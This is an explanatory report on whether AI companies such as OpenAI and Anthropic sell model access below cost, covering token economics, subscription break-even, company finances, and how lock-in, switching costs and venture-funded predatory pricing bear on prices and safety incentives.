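# Below-cost pricing of AI access: dependence, lock-in and safety incentives

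## How AI access is priced and what counts as below cost

Below-cost pricing of AI access means letting people use an AI model for less than it costs the supplier to provide. The main suppliers here build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google, Meta and several Chinese firms. Such a company typically gives some access away, sells more for a fixed monthly fee, and charges software developers by usage. The computing a subscriber uses can cost the company several times the fee.

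Critics see low AI prices as an old commercial strategy. Axios, in *Don't get used to cheap AI*, described the companies as "hooking users with low prices that won't last", likening them to Amazon and Uber. Critics also worry about safety, because people who have built their work around cheap AI may resist any limit on it, and a company whose customers cannot easily leave may have less reason to prevent harm. These concerns assume that AI is priced below cost, but AI has more than one cost, and the answer depends on which are counted.

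### Tokens, training and inference

Suppliers measure the use of a language model in tokens, which are small chunks of text such as a word or part of a word. Tom's Guide, in *'The math doesn't work'*, estimates that a quick question with a short answer uses a few hundred tokens. An agent, a model that works through a task over many steps, uses far more because it reads and writes more text as it plans, searches files, runs tools, checks the output and tries again.

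Training is the computation that produces a model, and it costs the same whether ten people use the model or a billion. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and its cost rises with every request. In practice, training is a recurring expense because rivals force companies to replace their models quickly. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) count only four months between OpenAI's release of GPT-5 and the release of its replacement. A supplier that wants to stay near the front therefore pays for research continually, and how much of that expense the price of access should cover is a matter of judgement.

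Some tokens also cost more than others. In *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) separate tokens into fresh input, text stored from earlier in a conversation, which is very cheap to reuse, and output, which is the most expensive. According to the financial-data company PitchBook (2026), output costs more because a model writes its answer one token at a time and each step uses scarce high-speed memory, whereas reading a prompt is cheap. Suppliers spread the expense by handling many requests together, so the cost of a token depends partly on how busy the machines are.

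### How companies sell access

Free tiers come with tight limits. OpenAI's mid-2026 *Pricing* page listed limited messages, uploads, images and use of the coding tool Codex for free users. Advertising can cover some of the expense. When OpenAI introduced Go, its cheapest paid plan, it announced that it would test adverts there and in the free tier.

A flat-rate plan is a subscription with a fixed monthly fee and a usage limit. IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Plans 2026* recorded OpenAI's prices on October 10, 2026 as $8 for Go, $20 for Plus, and $100, $200 or $500 for three versions of Pro. Subscribers do not see their limit in tokens. Megalaa and colleagues describe a meter that shows usage from 0 to 100% over five hours and over seven days, and each model and type of token moves it at a different rate. A supplier can keep the fee the same but change how much usage it buys by altering how fast the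 meter moves. A subscriber's utilization is the share of the limit they use.

Programs call a model directly through an application programming interface (API), and the customer pays a published price per million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the company's strongest generally available model at $8 for input and $40 for output. A job that reads 500,000 fresh tokens and writes 50,000 costs $4 for input and $2 for output, and a job twice the size costs twice as much. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE), notes that the big suppliers offer developers this linear pricing without subscription fees or volume discounts, and takes this as a sign that they are putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit.

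Larger organizations can sign enterprise contracts. Anthropic sells its Enterprise plan both through self-service and through sales staff, and customers can also buy its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. One arrangement in the TSE analysis is a minimum-spend plan, in which the buyer commits to spending a certain amount each month in return for a lower price per token. Consumer and business sales overlap, however. Axios cites figures from Ramp, a company that tracks business expenses, showing that 28% of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products in February went through personal consumer plans.

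### The forms a subsidy takes, and who pays

Free use is the plainest form of below-cost pricing. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users accounted for 40 to 50% of the computing power OpenAI used for inference in 2025.

A flat-rate plan subsidizes heavy users when their usage exceeds what the fee covers. SemiAnalysis ran long coding tasks on several subscriptions until the weekly limits ran out, then priced the tokens at API rates. TechSpot reports that the usage was worth up to $14,000 a month on a $200 ChatGPT plan and about $8,000 on a $200 Claude plan. (OpenAI has since halved the allowance on its $200 plan, according to Megalaa and colleagues.) *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers*, from PYMNTS, cites a much lower figure from the firm Finout, $600 to $1,500 for power users of the Claude plan. The SemiAnalysis figure is a ceiling that subscribers reach only if they use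 their whole allowance. All these figures are also based on retail prices. Tom's Guide notes that API prices are well above the supplier's computing costs, so the $14,000 is not a measure of OpenAI's loss on a customer.

Suppliers also give students and governments access for free or almost free. In August 2025 OpenAI offered the business version of ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Cloud credits are similar, but they give the customer an allowance to spend. In 2024 Amazon began letting start-ups spend free cloud credits on models from Anthropic, Meta and others.

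The remaining form is bundling, where a company adds AI to a product people already buy. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to household subscriptions for Word and Excel and raised the US price by $3 a month. *Imposing AI* (2025), a paper on manipulative interface design, criticizes companies for using such features as an excuse to raise fees. If so, subscribers who never use the assistant help pay for those who use it heavily.

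Investors are the obvious candidates to cover the gap in each case. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took 74% of all venture-capital money in February 2026. But the amount a company raises doesn't show how much it spends on cheap access. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for a stock-market listing, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Cloud partners also help cover the gap when they sell computing power at a discount, as Microsoft reportedly does for OpenAI.

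Other customers may cover the losses on below-cost access. Light users can offset heavy users who pay the same fee. The writer Cooper calls his wife the dream customer because she uses her AI subscription twice a day and would be profitable on any plan. Customers who pay by the token can also offset losses on subscribers as a group. Megalaa and colleagues roughly estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can use over 40% of its inference computing. Some companies can also cover losses with advertising revenue or profits from another business.

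### Three measures of cost

Suppose an AI company's only income comes from a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month.

Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more request or user. An average subscriber uses $8 worth of computing a month, so the marginal cost of adding one is $8. Machines that stand idle at night, customer support and card fees add $4 per subscriber, which brings the direct cost of serving customers to $12. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after that direct cost, here $8 of the $20 fee, or 40%. Researchers, training runs for the next model, marketing and offices cost another $14 per subscriber, for a total of $26. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after all running costs. It is minus 30% here, because costs exceed the fee by $6.

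| Measure of cost | Monthly cost per subscriber | Left from the $20 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost of an average subscriber | $8 | $12 |
| Direct cost of serving customers | $12 | $8 (gross margin 40%) |
| All running costs | $26 | minus $6 (operating margin −30%) |

The $20 price is above cost on the first two measures and below it on the last, so people who disagree about whether the company sells below cost can both be right. Whether a real company covers its costs can also depend on the measure. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gross margin during the GPT-5 period was about 30%, but that its operating margin was near zero even before counting research costs.

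Another disagreement is over whether to compare price and cost for the average customer, a single customer or a single request. A subscriber who runs agents all day might cost the invented company $60 a month, which would put the price below marginal cost for that subscriber even though it is above marginal cost for the average customer. On a flat-rate plan, the next request costs the subscriber nothing until the limit, so its price is always below the marginal cost of serving it. On its own, this is weak evidence of a subsidy, since the same is true of a gym visit on a monthly membership.

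Gross margin also depends on how a company accounts for free users. Suppose the invented company takes on two million of them at $1.50 each a month, or $3 million in total. If its accountants count this as a direct cost, the gross margin falls from 40% to 25%. If they count it as marketing, the gross margin stays at 40%. The operating margin drops to minus 45% either way. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that something like this explains a sudden jump in OpenAI's reported marketing costs in 2025. Gross margin cannot be worked out from total computing costs that combine inference with training, a point Sacra makes about Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026.

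Price lists also don't show whether access is sold below cost. Anthropic cut the API price of its top model from $10 and $50 per million tokens to $8 and $40 when Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1. The new model may be cheaper to run, or the company may have accepted a lower margin. PitchBook warns that a price cut made possible by better economics looks the same from outside as one funded by a subsidy.

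### Dependence and lock-in

Cheap access can create both dependence and lock-in, which are easy to confuse. Dependence is the loss a person or organization would suffer if all AI became unavailable. Lock-in means staying with one supplier because of switching costs, even though a rival's offer is better. Switching costs are the money, time and quality a customer loses by changing supplier.

A translation agency that produces nearly all its first drafts with AI, using whichever model is cheapest that week, depends heavily on AI but has hardly any lock-in. A bank might have a small internal help desk that is locked in to one supplier's model by two years of custom software, yet depend little on it. Moving the help desk to another supplier would be very difficult, but if it vanished, staff would telephone each other instead.

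The strength of lock-in is debatable. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, lists work that changing suppliers may require, including new testing, rebuilding software and retraining staff. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that a firm that writes its own software with AI can switch more easily than one tied to a conventional business application, because several suppliers offer comparable models and the firm keeps its code.

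The difference between dependence and lock-in matters for safety because the two have different remedies. Dependence affects whether anyone can restrict AI at all, because if a government suspends a whole class of models after an accident, every user who depends on them loses something, even those who could easily switch suppliers. If a single company is careless, customers can punish it by leaving, even if they could not go a day without AI, unless they are locked in.

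Burnat and Davidson (2026) build an economic model of this second problem in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. In their model, a customer who cannot credibly threaten to leave gains less from monitoring the supplier's system. Less monitoring produces less evidence of harm, so the supplier expects lower penalties and gains less from mitigation, the work that actually makes harm less likely.

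### The chain of claims

Put in order, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Companies sell access to AI below cost, on some stated measure of cost.
2. The low price brings in use that a price covering that cost would not.
3. This use turns into dependence on AI, lock-in to one supplier, or both.
4. The subsidy ends. Prices rise or limits tighten, and customers stay because leaving would hurt them more.
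5. Safety then suffers. Dependence makes it harder to impose safety restrictions, meaning limits on access, features or release that a company or government sets to reduce harm. Lock-in weakens the supplier's incentive to reduce harm, and companies with thin margins cut corners on safety.

The part about thin margins does not depend on the third claim, since a company can be short of money whether or not its customers are free to leave. A company could also put too little effort into safety for reasons unrelated to subsidies, even while charging well above cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two such reasons: many harms fall on people outside the transaction, and competition sharpens the trade-off between speed and safety.

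## Whether AI is sold below cost

OpenAI and Anthropic each charge their paying customers as a whole more than it costs to run the models for them. After paying for research, staff and free users, OpenAI makes a large loss, while Anthropic has been close to break-even since the spring of 2026. On flat-rate plans, whether the price covers the cost also depends on how much each subscriber uses the models.

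### OpenAI in 2025

Reports on OpenAI's 2025 finances give margins of 70% and 33%, and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. These figures differ mainly in which costs they include.

Bergen (2025), in *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says*, reported figures from The Information on OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, but not free users. The margin rose from about 35% in January 2024 to 52% at the end of 2024 and 70% in October 2025. The Information got the figures from one unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment.

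The 33% is a gross margin for the whole year, and it includes the cost of free users. From it, Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025. Around $4.5 billion of that went to serving paying users, according to press reports they cite, which leaves a little over $4 billion for free users. Subtracting only the cost of paying users from revenue of $13.1 billion gives a margin of 66%, which is plausible for a margin that rose from 52% to 70% during the year. Subtracting the cost of free users as well gives 33%.

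| Costs counted, OpenAI 2025 | Cost | Left from revenue of $13.1 billion | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for paying users | $4.5 billion | $8.6 billion | 66% |
| Computing for all users | $8.8 billion | $4.3 billion | 33% |
| All running costs | $34 billion | minus $20.9 billion | −160% |

OpenAI could therefore double its gross margin by counting free users' computing as marketing, without reducing its costs. The 66% figure is better for judging whether paying customers get AI below cost. The subsidy to free users is the $4.3 billion. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users by December, most of them on the free version, so the subsidy was roughly $5 per user for the year, or somewhat more because there were fewer users earlier in the year.

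OpenAI's reported cost of revenue for 2025, about $7.5 billion, implies a margin of 43%, which matches neither margin. The cost is too small to cover computing for all users and too large for paying users alone. Payments to Microsoft may explain the discrepancy. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and Sevilla and colleagues note that standard accounting would treat this as a cost of sales, although they leave it out of their own estimate. Twenty percent of $13.1 billion is $2.6 billion, and adding the $4.5 billion for paying users gives $7.1 billion. If this explanation is right, most of the computing for free users is recorded elsewhere in the accounts, probably under marketing. But neither company has confirmed the 20% rate, and the match is only approximate.

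The figure for OpenAI's operating loss comes from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and a loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in. Research was probably the largest cost, since Sevilla and colleagues estimate it at $15 billion.

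Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI, so even the gross margin is hard to interpret. If Microsoft sells OpenAI computing power at a discount, as it reportedly does, OpenAI's accounts understate the cost of providing the service, and Microsoft's shareholders pay for part of the subsidy.

OpenAI's losses have continued in 2026. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Costs were still more than twice revenue, even with some expenses excluded. This loss doesn't show whether OpenAI's prices cover inference, because it combines the cost of serving customers with the cost of research.

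### Whether GPT-5 paid for itself

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have both suggested that a model can earn back its development cost, and that their companies lose money because they are already paying for a bigger successor. If so, the losses look more like investment than a subsidy to customers. Sevilla and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-5.

OpenAI doesn't publish costs for individual models, so one estimate covers everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. It puts revenue at roughly $6 billion, based on OpenAI's reported monthly sales, which rose from about $1 billion in July to $1.7 billion in December. It assigns the period a share of the year's $8.8 billion inference bill in proportion to revenue, which comes to $4.1 billion, and adds $0.2 billion for servers and networking. That leaves a gross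 profit of just under $2 billion, or about 30% of revenue, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%.

This 30% does not independently confirm the reported 33%, because the method assumes that computing costs rise and fall with revenue and so largely applies the year's margin to GPT-5's four months. If GPT-5 was much cheaper or more expensive to run than earlier models, the estimate would not reflect the difference.

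Other running costs roughly equal the gross profit. Sevilla and colleagues add about $1 billion for staff, $0.5 billion for marketing and $0.2 billion for offices and administration. The staff figure is uncertain because it assumes that 40% of stock pay goes to people who keep the models running rather than to researchers. Their central estimate for the operating margin before research is −5%, with a range from −30% to 10%. Subtracting Microsoft's share of revenue would lower the margin further.

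Research costs are harder to assign to one model. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months between releasing o3, an earlier reasoning model, in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 then earned about $2 billion in gross profit in the four months after its release. At that rate, it would have needed about ten months as the leading model to cover the research, and longer to cover staff and marketing too, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

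The result depends on which research costs are assigned to GPT-5. Including the work on earlier reasoning models would make GPT-5 look worse, while assigning part of the $5 billion to later models that build on the same research would make it look better. Sevilla and colleagues call the calculation illustrative, which seems fair. It still counts against the suggestion that GPT-5 covered its costs, because more than half of the research cost would have to be assigned to other models for GPT-5 to break even.

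### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's official accounts are in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It appeared on October 26, and an amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. The annual accounts are audited, but the 2026 figures are not.

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving tokens to customers at $2.4 billion. That leaves a gross margin of 85%, the same figure Palazzolo gives in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. According to Kahn, the cost had risen 135% in a year, so it must have been about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that period was $1.16 billion, giving a gross margin of about 12%.

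A jump from 12% to 85% in one year is unusually large. Cheaper inference, fuller use of machines and a shift toward more expensive models could all have contributed. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) criticize the filing for omitting how many tokens Anthropic processed for customers and what it earned and spent per token. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed or which products sell above cost.

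Kahn's description also doesn't make clear whether the $2.4 billion includes people who use Claude for free. This matters less for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Anthropic's revenue exceeded its total spending on computing. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the half-year. Even if all of that had gone to serving customers rather than training models, Anthropic would have had 45% of its revenue left.

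Kahn also says that computing for research cost $9.7 billion, which cannot be right if all computing cost $8.95 billion. The higher figure is probably the whole research budget, including salaries. If nearly all of the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers went to computing, about $6.6 billion of the computing total went to research and every other use.

After all running costs, Anthropic has moved from loss to profit and back:

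| 2026 | Revenue | All computing | Left after computing | Operating result | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 28% | −$1.7 billion | −35% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 52% | $1.0 billion | 8% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 42% | −$0.6 billion | −3% |

Anthropic's computing cost two and a half times its revenue in the first quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The much larger net losses in the headlines, such as $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, are weak evidence about pricing. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that $94.3 billion of that loss involved no cash payment and came from Anthropic's rising valuation, which increased the value of the shares it owes to some investors.

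Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for the first half, a margin of 10%, which excludes share-based pay and non-cash gifts to charity. Share-based pay alone was $2.2 billion, and with everything included the company lost $693 million. Staff would presumably want cash if they didn't get shares, so the unadjusted loss is the better guide to whether prices cover all running costs. The business still did not need investors' cash to keep going during those six months. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that it generated about $3.45 billion in cash after capital spending, although Franzen notes that the timing of payments helped.

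The third-quarter loss had two main causes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the amendment, which attributes the loss to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Lower prices contributed less. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and contract discounts took about $600 million off revenue compared with the previous quarter.

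The short-term contracts also affect marginal cost. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic, which usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, to an airline that leases planes in advance. While some of that capacity is idle, serving one more request costs almost nothing. Once the capacity is full, Anthropic has to rent more at short notice, and in the third quarter such rentals made up about half of its computing expenses. The same API price can therefore be far above marginal cost in one quarter and much closer to it in the next.

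Future profits will be harder to compare with these. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accounting rules treat these leases more like investments, so a quarter's profit will depend partly on how Anthropic spreads their cost over time.

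### When a flat-rate plan loses money

Flat-rate plans are the likeliest place for a company to lose money on some of its customers, and a short formula shows when it happens. Let P be the monthly fee and V the value at API prices of everything a subscriber can use before reaching the limit. Let k be the supplier's cost of serving tokens as a share of their API price. A subscriber with utilization u uses tokens worth uV at API prices, which cost the supplier kuV to serve. The fee covers this cost exactly when kuV = P, so:

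Break-even utilization = P / (kV)

For the $200 plans that SemiAnalysis tested, V was about $8,000 for Claude and $14,000 for ChatGPT. The firm put break-even near 10% for Claude and 5.7% for ChatGPT. Solving for k gives 200 / (0.10 × 8,000) = 0.25 for Claude and almost exactly the same for ChatGPT, so the firm evidently takes serving costs to be about a quarter of API prices. The break-even point is very sensitive to this assumption:

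| Serving cost as a share of API price (k) | Claude plan, V = $8,000 | ChatGPT plan, V = $14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.7% |
| 0.50 | 5% | 2.9% |

With k at 0.25, a subscriber who uses the whole allowance costs Anthropic $2,000 a month or OpenAI $3,500. That is a heavy loss on a $200 fee, though only a quarter of the figures in the headlines. (The later halving of the ChatGPT allowance doubles that plan's break-even point to about 11%.)

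V also depends on how a subscriber uses the plan. Megalaa and colleagues point out that different models and types of token use up the allowance at rates that don't match the ratios between their API prices. The same plan is therefore worth different amounts to a programmer running agents and to someone having long conversations. Serving cost as a share of API price may also differ between them.

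Most subscribers don't use their whole allowance, and the plan makes money as long as average utilization stays below break-even. Suppose 100 people pay $200 each for the Claude plan, and k is 0.25. Five of them use their whole allowance and the other 95 use 3%. The heavy users cost $10,000 to serve and the light users $5,700, so the company keeps $4,300 of the $20,000 in fees. If three of the light users start leaving agents running all day and use their whole allowance, the total cost rises to $21,520 and the plan loses money.

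The API value of a subscriber's usage overstates the cost of serving it, and it isn't lost revenue either, since few people who use $8,000 of tokens on a $200 plan would pay $8,000 for them. The API value is more relevant when machines are full. If Anthropic has to turn away API customers to serve subscribers, it loses those sales, and the subscription costs it more than the computing bill. Megalaa and colleagues use similar reasoning when they estimate that subscriptions lower Anthropic's average revenue by about $36 million per megawatt of computing capacity.

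SemiAnalysis also estimates that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can use over 40% of its inference computing. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, gives subscription revenue from the accounts as $6.9 billion for the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of the total. SemiAnalysis's 10% therefore looks about half the true share, unless the share fell sharply in the autumn.

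Subscriptions brought in roughly $3.2 billion in the first half of the year. If subscribers accounted for 40% of the $2.4 billion that Anthropic spent on serving customers, serving them cost just under $1 billion, and their fees were about three times that. The fees would still have covered the cost if subscriptions had made up only 10% of Anthropic's revenue. At the same 40% share, subscriptions would have lost money only if serving all customers had cost more than $8 billion. That is about 90% of Anthropic's total computing spending, which would have left very little for training new models.

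Anthropic's subscribers as a group probably pay more than they cost to serve, but they pay far less for the same amount of computing than customers who pay by the token. If subscribers provide 21% of revenue and use 40% of inference, customers who pay by the token are charged about two and a half times as much for the same computing. With the SemiAnalysis revenue figure, they are charged six times as much. Subscriptions can reasonably be called "subsidized" in this sense, as long as the word doesn't imply that the average subscriber costs more to serve than they pay.

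### Does every complex query lose money?

Customers who pay by the token pay more for longer jobs, so the critics' stronger claim, that AI companies lose money on every complex query, is wrong for these customers. If serving costs are a quarter of the API price, Anthropic spends $1.50 on the $6 Fable 5.2 job in the earlier example and keeps $4.50. A job ten times as large would bring in ten times the surplus.

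According to Anthropic's accounts, its metered API sales as a whole brought in more than they cost to serve in the first half of 2026. Those sales earned $13.1 billion, while all of the company's computing, including training and its subscribers' usage, cost $8.95 billion. Particular jobs could still lose money if a customer has a large discount, or if a task is unusually expensive to run for the number of tokens it uses.

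On a flat-rate plan, a subscriber's profitability depends on their total usage for the month. With k at 0.25, a $200 fee covers the cost of serving $800 of usage at API prices, or about 133 jobs of the size above. That is more than four a day. A $20 plan covers 13 a month. A subscriber who runs one such job a week is therefore profitable on either plan, however complex the work.

Free queries lose money unless advertising covers their cost, and complex ones lose more. If all running costs count, including research, OpenAI also lost money on the average query in 2025, whether complex or simple, because it spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. But most research spending stays the same when someone asks one more question. More paid usage at a positive gross margin would have reduced OpenAI's loss, while more free usage would have increased it.

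## Why companies sell at a loss and when the law forbids it

Free users and the heaviest subscribers cost AI companies more than they bring in. What happens to prices later depends on why a company accepts these losses. A company that expects its customers to find leaving difficult will plan to raise prices, while one that expects its costs to fall may never need to. Competition law forbids below-cost pricing in only a few cases, mainly when a powerful company uses it to drive out rivals.

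### Winning customers who will find it hard to leave

A company may sell at a loss because it expects to earn the money back from the same customer later. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) gives the simplest model of this. Two identical companies compete for one customer, who buys one unit in each of two periods. Each unit costs c to supply, and switching suppliers after the first period costs the customer s. The companies cannot commit to the second-period price in advance. The customer values each unit at more than c + s, and money is worth the same in both periods.

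Suppose the cost of supplying the customer, c, is $30 and the cost of switching, s, is $12. In the second period, the company without the customer is willing to sell at its cost of $30. Switching would cost the customer another $12, so the current supplier can charge just under $42 and keep the sale. The companies compete for that later $12 profit when they set their first price. If one offered $20, it would lose $10 now and gain $12 later, so the other would offer slightly less. The first price ends up at $18, where the loss cancels out the later profit.

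| | First price | Second price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| Switching cost of $12 | $18 (c − s) | $42 (c + s) | $60 |

The price more than doubles, from well below cost to well above it, but the customer still pays $60 in total and neither company makes a profit overall. Farrell and Klemperer write that there is "nothing predatory" about the low first price. Customers get the discount even if they don't foresee the increase, because the companies compete with each other.

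Subscriptions renew many times, so the later price can be closer to cost. Farrell and Klemperer also describe a market where new companies can always enter and each customer has some chance of leaving after every period. If the chance of staying is 80% and interest is ignored, the first price is $20.40 and every later price is $32.40. The price still rises by the full switching cost of $12, but it ends up only $2.40 above cost. An average customer makes four more payments, which together earn back the $9.60 discount.

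The total a customer pays can also go up. Suppose the switching cost in the two-period example is $35. Competition would push the first price to minus $5, but a company that paid people to sign up would attract many who took the money and never came back. If companies stop at a price of zero, the customer pays nothing in the first period and $65 in the second, and the winner keeps a $5 profit. Free AI plans are already at this limit. Companies may also spend their expected profits on advertising instead of discounts, which leaves customers worse off even if the companies gain nothing.

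Low early prices also distort what people buy. When printers are cheap and ink is expensive, for example, people buy a better printer than they need and then print too little (Klemperer 2005, *Network Effects and Switching Costs*). Klemperer adds that many companies have to charge old and new customers the same price. AI subscriptions usually work this way. With a single price, a company with many locked-in customers loses more from a price cut, so it tends to charge more, and a smaller rival can win the new customers.

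Economists disagree about whether switching costs raise prices overall. Klemperer's *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (1987) used a model to show that they can weaken competition from the start, because customers respond less to a company's early discounts if they know that a larger market share will lead it to charge more later. According to his 2005 survey, switching costs raise profits in most theoretical models, but there is little convincing evidence from real markets.

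*Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) challenges the usual view that switching costs raise prices. In the paper's model, a company wants to charge its existing customers more, but it also wants to attract customers who will then tend to stay. If switching costs are moderate, a high price drives too many existing customers away, and the incentive to attract customers can outweigh the incentive to charge more. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi fitted the model to purchases of packaged goods, where the switching cost is mostly habit. In the 2009 version of the paper, simulated prices were up to 18% lower with switching costs than without. The result may not apply to a company that has built years of software around one AI model, but it suggests that an ordinary subscriber's mild preference for a familiar chatbot needn't lead to higher prices.

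### Other reasons for low prices

A company can also sell cheaply to learn from its users. Wansley and Weinstein (2023), in *Venture Predation*, a law article on startups that sell below cost, accept that young companies often charge little or nothing for an early version while they test demand and features. An AI company can learn which tasks people want done and where its model fails. Once it learns little from extra users, it no longer has this reason to discount, and it only has to raise the price to cost. Learning is probably a weak explanation for a free service as large as ChatGPT, since a company with 900 million weekly users should learn little from the next million.

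Low prices make more sense where there are network effects, meaning that a product becomes more useful to each user as others join, as telephones do. The effect can also be indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software. A company may subsidize early users until the network is large, then raise the price. Unlike the customer in the two-period example, the people who pay the high price may not have had the earlier low price to compensate them. Klemperer also warns that network effects can make it almost impossible for new companies to enter, which makes it easier for a company that has driven out a rival to recover its losses.

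Network effects explain low prices on ride-hailing apps better than they explain low prices for chatbots. Passengers wait less when an app has more drivers, and drivers spend less time without a fare when it has more passengers. But someone who uses ChatGPT to draft letters gains almost nothing when another person signs up. Developers may build more tools for a popular model, but they can adapt many of those tools to work with a rival's model.

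Companies may also set prices with future costs in mind. According to TSE, the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by around 90% in 16 months. If a supplier's costs fell steadily at that rate, a service that costs $30 to provide today would cost $15 in about five months. The supplier could charge $15 from the start, lose money until then, and make a profit afterwards without raising the price. This works only if customers keep using the same kind of model. A supplier that moves them to a more expensive model, or lets them run much longer tasks for the same fee, starts losing money again.

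Finally, what looks like a subsidy may be price discrimination, which means charging some customers more than others relative to what they cost to serve. TSE bases its explanation on work by the economists Alex Smolin, Dirk Bergemann and Alessandro Bonatti. A supplier cannot see what each task is worth to a user, so it offers several plans and lets people choose. The plans that earn the most usually give heavy users a lower average price per token. Anthropic's $200 plan, called Max 20x, costs ten times as much as the $20 plan. If it allows 20 times the usage, as its name suggests, someone who uses the whole allowance pays half as much per token as someone who uses up the smaller plan.

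Price discrimination could explain why subscribers pay so much less than API customers, as long as the average subscriber pays enough to cover the cost of serving them. The supplier then has no loss to recover and no reason to end the discount later. It might even add discounts, since TSE expects cheap open-source models to push suppliers to lower prices for mid-range users.

TSE is less convincing when it treats linear API prices as a sign that companies are putting growth first. In its analysis, the efficient price of a token equals its marginal cost, but SemiAnalysis's break-even figures imply that API prices are about four times the cost of serving. Suppliers may want more developers to build on their models, but they don't appear to be giving up their margin to attract them.

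### Investors who sell before the losses are recovered

The most harmful reason for selling at a loss is to drive out rivals. In predatory pricing, a company sells below cost until its rivals leave the market, then charges more than it could have with them still there. Economists at the University of Chicago doubted that this would often be profitable. John McGee argued in 1958 that the predator loses more than its victims because it sells more, and that rivals can close temporarily and return when the price rises.

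Recovering the losses is hard even if the rivals stay away. Suppose a company with 10 million customers charges each $12 a month less than cost for two years, losing $2.88 billion. To earn that back, it must charge $12 a month above the competitive price for two more years without losing any customers. If a third of them leave, it needs three years.

Later economists showed that predation can still be rational when rivals and their lenders don't know the predator's costs. A bank may refuse to lend to a rival if it believes the predator is more efficient. In what Wansley and Weinstein call venture predation, the investors who pay for the low prices can make money even if the company never recovers its losses.

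Venture capitalists invest other people's money in young companies, usually through funds that last about ten years. Most of the companies fail or grow slowly, so the fund depends on one or two that grow enormously. Selling below cost can produce that growth. The early investors and founders then sell their shares to people who believe the company will eventually charge monopoly prices. If it never does, the later investors bear the loss.

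Uber is the main example. It raised around $24 billion from private investors and used the money to lower fares and raise drivers' pay. By early 2015 it had more than 90% of the US ride-hailing market, but it had operating losses of about $12 billion from 2014 to 2018 and didn't report an operating profit until the second quarter of 2023. The venture firm Benchmark, which had invested $9 million in Uber in 2011, sold $900 million of its shares in 2018. After Uber's stock-market listing in 2019, Benchmark's total return was about $5.8 billion, more than 600 times its investment.

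Benchmark also profited from WeWork, which rented out shared offices and opened branches near its competitors. According to Wansley and Weinstein, Benchmark made about 15 times its investment by selling shares before WeWork's planned listing in 2019. The listing collapsed after the company had to publish its accounts. SoftBank, a later investor, invested or lent more than $20 billion and lost most of it.

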